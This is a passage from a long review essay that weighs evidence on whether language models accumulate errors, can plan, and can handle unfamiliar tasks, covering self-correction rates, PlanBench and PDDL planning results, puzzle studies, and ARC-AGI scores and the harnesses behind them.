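The models did much worse on errors they had made themselves. Tsui collected mistakes that models had left uncorrected and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These mistakes are harder than average, since the collection leaves out any that the models had already caught. Even so, most of the errors that remain in a model's answer may be ones it cannot recognize, even when they are presented as a user's.

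### Fitting curves to real answers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested the recoverable-error model by treating each step as a round in which a language model was given its last answer and answered the question again. They measured how often the language model kept a right answer and how often it fixed a wrong one, then used these rates to predict its accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy across eight language models and eight datasets.

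In another test, Llama 3 8B started with sets of answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct. Its accuracy ended at the same level every time, as the formula r/(e + r) predicts, so it fell from 100% and rose from 0%.

The formula also helps explain why self-correction failed in 2023. Reviewing answers improves accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below r/(e + r), so the better a model's first answers are, the harder it is to improve them by asking again. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on school math. If it changed 1 in every 100 right answers to a wrong one, it would have had to fix 21 in every 100 wrong ones just to keep that accuracy.

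Yang and colleagues tested mostly small models on short questions for at most five rounds, and in each round the model saw only its latest answer. This setup makes it easier for the rates to stay constant. In a long chain of thought, a model also reads everything it wrote earlier, including conclusions based on an error. The researchers say their theory does not cover this case.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a different curve for longer outputs. The study tested GPT-5, two versions of Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on three tasks that repeat one simple operation: replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum physics. An answer counted only if all of it was right, and the models could not use tools such as a calculator.

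If errors were independent, accuracy would fall by the same proportion with each added position. Hou and colleagues rejected this pattern for all 19 combinations of model and task they measured. Accuracy usually stayed high on short problems and then fell faster than LeCun's formula allows. The length at which a model got half its answers right ranged from 7 to 344 positions, far below the amount of text these models can process at once.

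They described the curves with a formula in which the error rate itself grows with length:

P(correct) = exp(−b × N × a^(N−1))

Here N is the number of positions, b is the starting error rate, and a is the factor by which the rate grows with each added position. If a is 1, the errors are independent. With b = 0.001 and a = 1.022, which gives one of the steeper curves in the reported range, a model gets about 95% of its answers right at 30 positions, 54% at 90 and 2% at 150. If the error rate stayed constant after the first 30 positions, the model would get about 84% right at 90 and 75% at 150.

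Other formulas with a similar drop fitted the data equally well, and Hou and colleagues do not know what causes the drop. They also put ten problems in each prompt, so the models wrote more text than the length of a single problem suggests. But the result is a problem for anyone who rejects LeCun's argument because errors are not independent, since without independence the outcome can also be worse than his formula predicts.

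Gemini 2.5 Pro could multiply longer strings when it divided the work. Its accuracy fell to 50% at about 80 symbols when it worked on the whole string, at 136 when it split the string into two pieces and calculated them separately, and at 155 with three pieces. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less because it often made a mistake when joining pieces it had calculated correctly.

Arbuzov and colleagues offer a more optimistic formula. They argue that most tokens are easy to predict from the text around them, and that only a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims or logical connections, decide whether an answer is right. If there are k key tokens among n, and the others almost never cause an error, the chance of a correct answer depends on k:

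P(correct) ≈ (1 − e[key])^k

Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fit this formula to model outputs. Their evidence is that about 5% to 10% of tokens are key. If that share stays fixed as the text grows, accuracy still declines exponentially, but more slowly. With an error rate of 1% on key tokens, a 10,000-token answer with 900 key tokens would be right about once in 8,500 attempts. The formula avoids this exponential decline only if longer answers contain a smaller proportion of key tokens, which they assume but do not measure.

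### What is left of LeCun's argument

LeCun's argument holds for outputs in which every token must be right and the model can't revise any. Hou and colleagues found a limit of this kind even in the reasoning models GPT-5 and Grok 4. The argument also applies to irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, since r is zero for those errors.

It does not show that errors must accumulate in every autoregressive model. DeepSeek-R1 writes one token at a time, yet it recovered from most of the errors that Silver and colleagues inserted. Developers increased r by changing the training, without the major redesign that LeCun considered necessary.

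LeCun's own design relies on a world model. Sawtell-Rickson points out that world models also make errors, which build up as they predict further ahead. LeCun's planner deals with this by carrying out only the first few actions before observing the world again. A language model has a similar chance to correct itself when a harness gives it the result of a failed test.

It is still unclear whether e and r stay constant over very long tasks. If e rose from 0.01 to 0.1 while r stayed at 0.2, the share of steps on track would fall from 95% to 67%. The share would also fall if errors became harder to repair as a model built more work on them.

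Miranda (2026) proposes a test of this in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. He would have models produce outputs of different lengths that a program can check, such as formal proofs, and compare how well three curves fit their success rates: LeCun's formula, a curve that allows for recovery, and a constant success rate at every length. He has not reported any results.

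A good version of this test would use the model's own errors, because inserted ones may be easier to notice. It would run for thousands of steps and record how often the model repairs mistakes and how often it abandons correct work. Researchers would need to run it once with the checking program's verdicts hidden from the model and once with them visible. If accuracy leveled off with the verdicts hidden, the model would be correcting itself. If it leveled off only with the verdicts visible, Kambhampati would be right that the model needs an external verifier. If it kept falling in both cases, long answers would be doomed, but LeCun's formula would explain this only if errors were independent and permanent.

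## Can language models now solve planning problems?

In September 2024, about a week after OpenAI released o1-preview, Kambhampati's group tested it on PlanBench, their set of machine-checked planning problems. No ordinary language model had solved more than 376 of the 600 Blocksworld problems, or more than 26 when misleading words replaced the usual ones. The group published o1-preview's scores in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (large reasoning models).

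### The jump with o1-preview

| Version of the problems | o1-preview solved | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plain words | 587 of 600 (97.8%) | 40 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words | 317 of 600 (52.8%) | 83 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld, random strings | 224 of 600 (37.3%) | 111 seconds |

The group wrote a new version in PDDL, with random strings for names, in case the older disguised version was in o1's training data. GPT-4 had solved only 10% of the Mystery problems even when the prompt explained how to translate each misleading word back into the ordinary one. o1-preview's improvement therefore came from more than better recall of what people write about blocks. But replacing the names with random strings still lowered its score by more than 60% relative to the plain version.

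o1-preview also did worse on problems that needed longer plans. The 600 problems need at most 16 steps. The group also tried 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions take 20 to 40 steps. o1-preview solved 23.6% of them, mostly ones with solutions under 28 steps. Its hidden reasoning stopped getting longer as the problems got harder, and the group suspected that OpenAI had capped its length in the preview. If so, the cap may account for some of the drop.

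Planning also includes recognizing that no plan exists, as when an engineer wants to show that an attacker has no route through a network. The group made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a requirement to the goal. o1-preview correctly called 27 of them impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. On the version with random strings, it identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. This was some progress, since earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible. But a planner that searches every reachable arrangement can determine whether a plan exists, and o1-preview was wrong too often to have done that.

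Running a hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. The group spent $1,897.55 on the o1 models in under a week. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every problem in all three versions in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

### Eight domains and 360 new problems

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, November 2025) reports a much harder test than arranging five blocks. The researchers generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, using the competition's own settings for size. The Blocksworld problems had between 5 and 477 blocks. Because the problems were new, the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

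Each prompt gave the rules and the problem in PDDL, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. The model had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL, the validator that PlanBench uses, then checked the plan step by step. The model received no feedback from VAL, unlike in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo loop, so any plan that passed was the model's own.

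For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran LAMA, a strong conventional planner, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem. LAMA solved 204 of the 360 problems, and GPT-5 solved 205.

| Domain (45 problems each) | What the plan has to do | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks into given towers | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
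| Floortile | Paint a floor in a pattern with several robots | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet and send the data | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares without pulling | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |
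| Total | | 204 | 205 | 152 |

The tie depends on the choice of domains. GPT-5 solved more problems than the planner LAMA in Childsnack and Spanner (83 to 33) but fewer in the other six domains (122 to 171). It fell furthest behind LAMA in Rovers, where DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved even fewer problems, 9 and 6.

A language model can outperform planners like LAMA in the Spanner domain, where a worker walks one way towards the gate and each spanner breaks after one use. These planners choose their next step with estimates that largely ignore what an action uses up, so they can arrive with too few spanners. Picking up every spanner on the way solves this at any problem size, and the strategy is easy to think of. GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner problems.

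Corrêa and colleagues later added newer models to the paper and retitled it *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. In the revised version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-5's score was unchanged at 205. With one attempt at each problem, a lead of 11 is too small to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better planner, and another mix of domains could reverse it. The gap between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be due to chance.

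Some of the valid plans in the first version ran to more than 500 steps. A model that made one uncorrected mistake per hundred steps would complete a 500-step plan less than once in a hundred tries. The models that produced these plans must have had much lower error rates on those problems, or caught their mistakes in the chain of thought before writing out the plan.

These results refute the claim that no autoregressive language model can produce correct plans for new problems without a verifier's help. R1 alone is enough to show this, even if OpenAI and Google run undisclosed search software behind their models, because R1 solved 157 of the 360 problems and DeepSeek published its weights and training method.

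### When the names are gone

Corrêa and colleagues also gave the models every problem with all the names of actions, conditions and objects replaced by random strings.

| Model | Plain | Random strings | Share of plain score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

GPT-4 lost nearly all of its score when PlanBench's problems were disguised. All four of these models kept more than half of theirs, on harder problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less than GPT-5 despite coming out months earlier, so the difference between them is probably due to how Google and OpenAI train their models and not simply to progress over time.

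Gemini 2.5 Pro's total changed less than its results in individual domains. When the problems were disguised with random strings, it solved 28 in Blocksworld, up from 21, but only 9 in Miconic, down from 23. Some of this variation must be chance. The model also used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems it solved than on the plain ones. A system that only looked up answers would not need the extra reasoning, but one that first had to work out what kind of problem it was facing might.

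Replacing the words in a planning problem with random strings doesn't change the structure of its rules. Disguised Blocksworld still has four actions, two involving one object and two involving a pair, and each action has another that undoes it. Anyone who knows planning problems well could recognize it. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized four of the eight disguised domains. This weakens the test, because a model that has identified a domain can use whatever it learned about that domain in training.

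The model solved seven fewer problems across the four domains it recognized and seven fewer across the four it didn't. If recognition explained its success, its scores should have held up in the first group and collapsed in the second. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can plan from rules alone, but it comes from one model on 180 unrecognized problems, and a model may use a resemblance without mentioning it. However, GPT-4 scored 10% even with a full translation key, so knowing the underlying domain isn't enough to solve the problems.

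Names matter more to ordinary language models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B on 40 Blocksworld problems, replacing a growing share of the action and condition names with meaningless tokens. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. It always attempted a plan, and it failed by writing malformed or illegal actions.

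The study varied only the names, so it separates the effect of vocabulary from the difficulty of the problem better than a comparison between two sets of problems would. But 40 problems are too few to tell neighboring levels apart, and these were small, with at most 8 blocks and 12 steps. Qwen 2.5-72B is a 2024 model that was not trained to write long chains of thought, so its results support Kambhampati's claim about the kind of system he originally described but are not evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Debnath and colleagues repeat in their introduction that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning problems, though models had already scored higher in 2025.

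### Puzzles that models still fail

The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three frame with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. All 181,440 solvable positions are within 31 moves of the goal, so a computer can search them easily. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 50 random positions without letting them run code.

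GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on solved at most 30% of the puzzles, using a prompt that included three worked examples of a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle under any prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Most failures were illegal moves, which means the models had lost track of the board. Schepanowski and Ling then let the models continue from the last legal position, with up to three more attempts. GPT-5 reached 68% when the prompt also identified its mistake and gave the length of the shortest solution. For each puzzle it solved, it took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, where 21 moves would have been enough.

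In a final experiment, software gave the model a list of legal moves and made the one it picked, repeating this up to 50 times. No model solved a single puzzle. Every GPT-5 attempt ended because the model returned to an earlier position. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they do not have to keep track of the rules.

This experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Each prompt showed only the current board, the legal moves and the last move. The model had no record of the positions it had already visited, so it could be sure of avoiding them only by working out a complete solution from scratch at every turn. A person with no memory of the last ten moves might go in circles too. The 30% result is more informative because it shows that GPT-5 was unreliable on a problem with a tiny search space in the same year that it tied with LAMA on much larger ones.

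Apple researchers had started a louder argument five months earlier. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
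- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one gap.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World is another version of the block-stacking problem.

On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell almost to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing, and Kambhampati gives the same explanation. Putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help.

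Lawsen (2025) raised three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted those cases as failures. Long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi come close to the models' output limits, and some models had stopped early and written that they were keeping the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he notes that he ran few trials.

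Lawsen was right about River Crossing. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs, along with the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks. Output limits are a weaker explanation for the Tower of Hanoi failures. Lawsen estimated that a model with 64,000 tokens has room for 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues also found that with eight disks the first illegal move came around move 40 of 255, long before length could be a problem. The program is also weak evidence, because it is a standard exercise in programming courses that a model could write from memory, which would be consistent with both Kambhampati's view and Lawsen's.

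Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, which removes the problem of length, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. Their moves were mostly legal but went back and forth without progress toward a solution.

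On River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, the solution repeats one pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back. With a boat for three, the solution is much shorter, but finding it takes a search, because the pairs have to split up and most sequences of crossings lead to a dead end.

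The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of planning, because each move follows from a simple rule. It mainly tests whether the model can apply that rule hundreds of times without a slip. A constant error rate per move would produce a sudden collapse in accuracy, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. R1 solved 18% of its attempts with eight disks, and at a constant error rate it would solve 43% with seven and 3% with nine. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors may therefore describe these results fairly well. But random slips don't explain all the failures. When Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always write its most probable token, which removes the randomness, it failed at eight disks every time.

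*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the problem persists in newer models. It covers nine puzzles and models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and again describes a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi.

Voting among a language model's answers can suppress its errors on long tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), researchers solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, by giving each move to a separate call of a language model. For each move, they discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable and collected more until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. No program checked the moves. The researchers divided up the task themselves, however, so the result leaves open whether the models could have planned the division.

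### Cost and quality

Conventional planners use orders of magnitude less computation than language models to solve problems already written in PDDL. Corrêa and colleagues ran the planner LAMA on a single processor core, and they cite an estimate that R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. They paid about $100 for GPT-5's answers, or roughly 14 cents a problem if that covers both the plain and the disguised sets, and $9 for R1's. Both models cost much less per problem than o1-preview, which cost 42 cents for each five-block problem a year earlier.

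A language model's plan also needs to be checked by a validator before anyone can rely on it, whereas LAMA can fail to find a plan but never returns a wrong one. Neither guarantees the shortest plan in this test, because Corrêa and colleagues stopped LAMA at the first plan it found and accepted any valid plan from the models. Other conventional planners can guarantee the shortest plan, though their searches take longer, and no published result suggests that a language model can do this.

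For this reason Kambhampati's group recommends having a cheap model translate a problem into PDDL and a planner solve it. That is good engineering advice wherever the rules are exact, but it isn't evidence that language models can't plan, because a model can be slow and costly and still plan.

### What is left of the retrieval hypothesis

Kambhampati originally claimed that language models rebuild plans from remembered text. This is no longer a plausible account of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved new problems with hundreds of objects, under random names, in domains it did not recognize. The claim still fits GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also fits part of what R1 and GPT-5 do, since they solve at least a quarter fewer problems when random names replace the meaningful ones.

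The evidence leaves open a weaker version of the claim, closer to Chollet's picture of a store of small programs, in which the models may remember procedures rather than plans. For example, a model can put all the blocks on the table before building any tower, or have an elevator fetch its passengers one at a time. Procedures like these work without search in several of the eight domains, at any size and under any names. They would also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 pairs across a river but struggled with five. Sokoban is harder to explain this way, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out and no simple procedure avoids every such trap. GPT-5 solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and 7 when the names were random.

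A model that solves new problems in an old domain may still be using a procedure it remembers from training. Planning researchers have published programs that generate problems for many of these domains, and an AI company could use them to produce any amount of training data. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), researchers trained Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion weights, to write plans, and it became almost perfect on problems like those in its training set. It is not publicly known whether Google or OpenAI trained their large models in a similar way.

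Changing the rules, not just the names, would settle the matter. In Blocksworld, for example, researchers could allow only three towers on the table. The usual recipe would then fail because the table would not have room for all the blocks. A model that relies on the recipe would write illegal plans, while one that works from the rules would look for another way. Researchers could alter each of the eight domains like this, add a few new ones and use random names throughout.

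Changed rules may also make a problem harder for any solver, so each altered problem would need to be paired with an equally difficult one from the original domain. Debnath and colleagues found that a classical estimate, which takes little computation and assumes that actions never undo anything, ranked problems in nearly the same order as the length of their shortest plan. The average correlation across three domains was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Long plans are not always hard to find, as River Crossing shows, so it would help to also count the positions that a conventional planner has to examine.

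If a model did much worse on the altered problems than on their partners, Kambhampati would be right that its success depends on familiarity, even if it remembers a method rather than a plan. If it did about equally well on both, and failed more often on problems that need more search, retrieval would explain little of its performance. The researchers would have to keep the altered rules private until they finished testing, and run each problem several times, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's uneven results across domains show how misleading a single attempt can be.

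## Can language models now handle unfamiliar tasks?

Chollet's ARC puzzles come close to the test that planning research still lacks. Each puzzle has its own rule, and ARC Prize keeps many of the puzzles off the internet. Before December 2024, the leading commercial models solved less than a fifth of the semi-private puzzles without extra software, and Chollet had taken this as a sign that language models fail at anything new. The best models now solve nearly all of the original puzzles and have also caught up with two harder versions. Whether that counts against his view depends on how unfamiliar the tasks still were when the models solved them.

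### o3 and the original puzzles

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, on 100 semi-private puzzles and 400 public ones. OpenAI asked for two settings, which differed in how many separate attempts the model made at each puzzle.

| Samples per puzzle | Semi-private puzzles | Public puzzles | Cost per semi-private puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | $26 |
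| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates, which ARC Prize has revised twice, most recently using the price of a later model, o3-pro. ARC Prize paid people about $5 a puzzle. The larger setting used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one and roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles, raising o3's score just above the 85% that Chollet had given for average people.

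OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, about 300 of them, and gave no further details. ARC Prize permits this and publishes those puzzles so that solvers can learn the format and the basic concepts. The test puzzles follow different rules. ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the training helped. OpenAI's statement is consistent with both the modest training that Chollet had said he would accept and the training to the test that he had ruled out.

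The same report mentions that a large ensemble of contest entries, which used little computing power and were written only for ARC, could solve 81% of ARC Prize's fully private puzzles. Any system's score of around 80% on the original puzzles was therefore no longer good evidence of general ability.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested, so the December scores do not apply to the o3 that customers used. The original puzzles no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to 20 November 2026, are tied at 98.5%.

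### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, according to the dates on its *Blog*. It keeps the colored grids and worked examples but uses more complex rules. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle and at least two of them solved it without training. Each puzzle is therefore within human ability, although a typical person would not solve them all.

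Scores dropped on the new version. In June 2025 ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4 first with 8.6%, followed by the released o3 with 6.5%. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the 360 planning problems in Corrêa and colleagues' test, scored 1.3%. Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which answer without a long chain of thought, solved none of the tasks. A year later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 89.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026.

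Part of the early progress came from software around the models. Chollet and colleagues call the method a refinement loop. In the versions that search for a program, it works like this:

1. A language model reads the example pairs and writes several candidate rules, either in English or as Python programs.
2. The system applies each candidate to the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs.
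3. It turns the mismatches into feedback, and the model revises its candidates.
4. The loop repeats until a rule reproduces every example. The system then applies that rule to the test grid.

In late 2025, a company called Poetiq built a refinement harness around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The harness resembles Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo, but VAL checks a plan against rules that a person wrote, while the refinement loop checks a guess against examples that every solver receives. This check adds no knowledge about the puzzle, so the 23-point gain came from letting the model keep trying.

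Chollet and colleagues expected companies to move such loops behind their own interfaces, where customers cannot see them. That may explain some of the later scores, but it is less likely to explain how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights are public, solved 72.9% of ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026.

The 2025 contest, whose entries had to be cheap to run, also bears on the dispute about architecture. The runner-up solved 16.5% of the private puzzles with a diffusion language model, which revises a whole answer over several passes instead of writing it in order. The team had used an autoregressive model the year before and improved substantially by switching. But the winning entry, which solved 24%, built on that team's older autoregressive system. It added many synthetic puzzles and still trained the model a little more on each test puzzle's examples.

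Much smaller programs did surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, close to Claude Opus 4's score on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has 76,000 weights, starts from random values, and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. These results support Chollet's view that solving a new puzzle is separate from having read a great deal. They also make ARC scores harder to interpret, since a system can score respectably and be unable to do anything else.

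### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, drops the worked examples. Each task is a small turn-based game on a grid with several levels. The model receives a text version of the screen and the level number, chooses an action, and receives the next screen. It isn't told what the actions do or what counts as winning, so it has to experiment.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the solver needs. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. This applies part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, because the number of actions measures how much experience of a game the solver needed to master it. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3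 benchmark* (2026), two employees estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%.

Language models began near zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18%. The rest of the year looked like this:

| Date listed (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
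| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The Brazilian site TecStudio reported in a 2026 headline that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but that users were still finding faults in the model (*GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*).

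Skill at the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 evidently does not guarantee skill at the games in ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score within about two points of each other on ARC-AGI-2, but Sonnet's score on ARC-AGI-3 is 28 times as high as Inkling's.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the September model played. It wrote notes in its own shorthand as it explored a game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two mechanisms, colored 8 and 10, in the right order. Others recorded which control did what, or where the player stood and which way it faced. Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games, but it found that once a leading model has worked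 out how a game functions, it usually finishes in about as few moves as a person.

In a separate test, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a navigation program, added rules for combat and the guards' patrols, and used another script to compare its predictions with what the game showed. LeCun had argued that training on text does not provide a good enough world model for planning. In these games, Astra built a world model as it played and used it to plan. The games are easier than the physical world, though, because the same action in the same position always has the same effect. ARC Prize also notes that their rules and goals are closed-ended.

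### The gap between the harnesses

Astra's 99.95% in the table depends on the test setup. ARC Prize tested the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own tools for managing long sessions, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarize the session when it gets too long. Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

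OpenAI had found the cause in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI reran the 25 public games with the reasoning kept and old material summarized, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. Schepanowski and Ling's 8-puzzle experiment had the same weakness.

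ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it uses one standard setup without company-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. By September it was publishing both figures. These are Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
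| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning generally helped in the Standard harness but made little difference in the adapter. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the adapter beat Astra at full effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning.

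The 61-point gap in the bottom row is hard to explain by lost reasoning alone. If "none" really switches hidden reasoning off, the adapter had little of it to preserve, so most of the gap must come from something else, probably the handling of the long record of moves. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports a score with only one of the two features turned on. In the Standard column, Astra did better with reasoning set to "none" than with a little, perhaps because more of its thinking went into the notes, which are kept, when it had no hidden reasoning.

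Whatever the mechanism, the gap is good evidence that many of the failures in the Standard harness were failures of memory. The adapter gives the model its own earlier thinking and a summary of what has happened, which a human player would already have. It does not contain the rules of any game and, unlike an external verifier, does not check the model's moves. The adapter's score is the relevant one for judging whether the system can master an unfamiliar game.

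Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher view, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization and on software closed to rival developers. ARC Prize's account of the adapter does not support the claim about prompt optimization. On the claim about closed software, OpenAI recommends the same two settings to anyone who builds on its models, and ARC Prize documents both harnesses in an open repository. However, rivals cannot use OpenAI's version of them, and outsiders cannot read the reasoning the adapter preserves.

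However, the adapter's score is a poor basis for comparing models. Many outlets, including TNW by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score on that harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large rise, eightfold in eight weeks. The *Results* table makes the same mistake easy because it does not name the harness, and its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches only the adapter run. Other companies' models have since scored above 95%, and those scores may also come from adapters.

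### Were the tasks still new?

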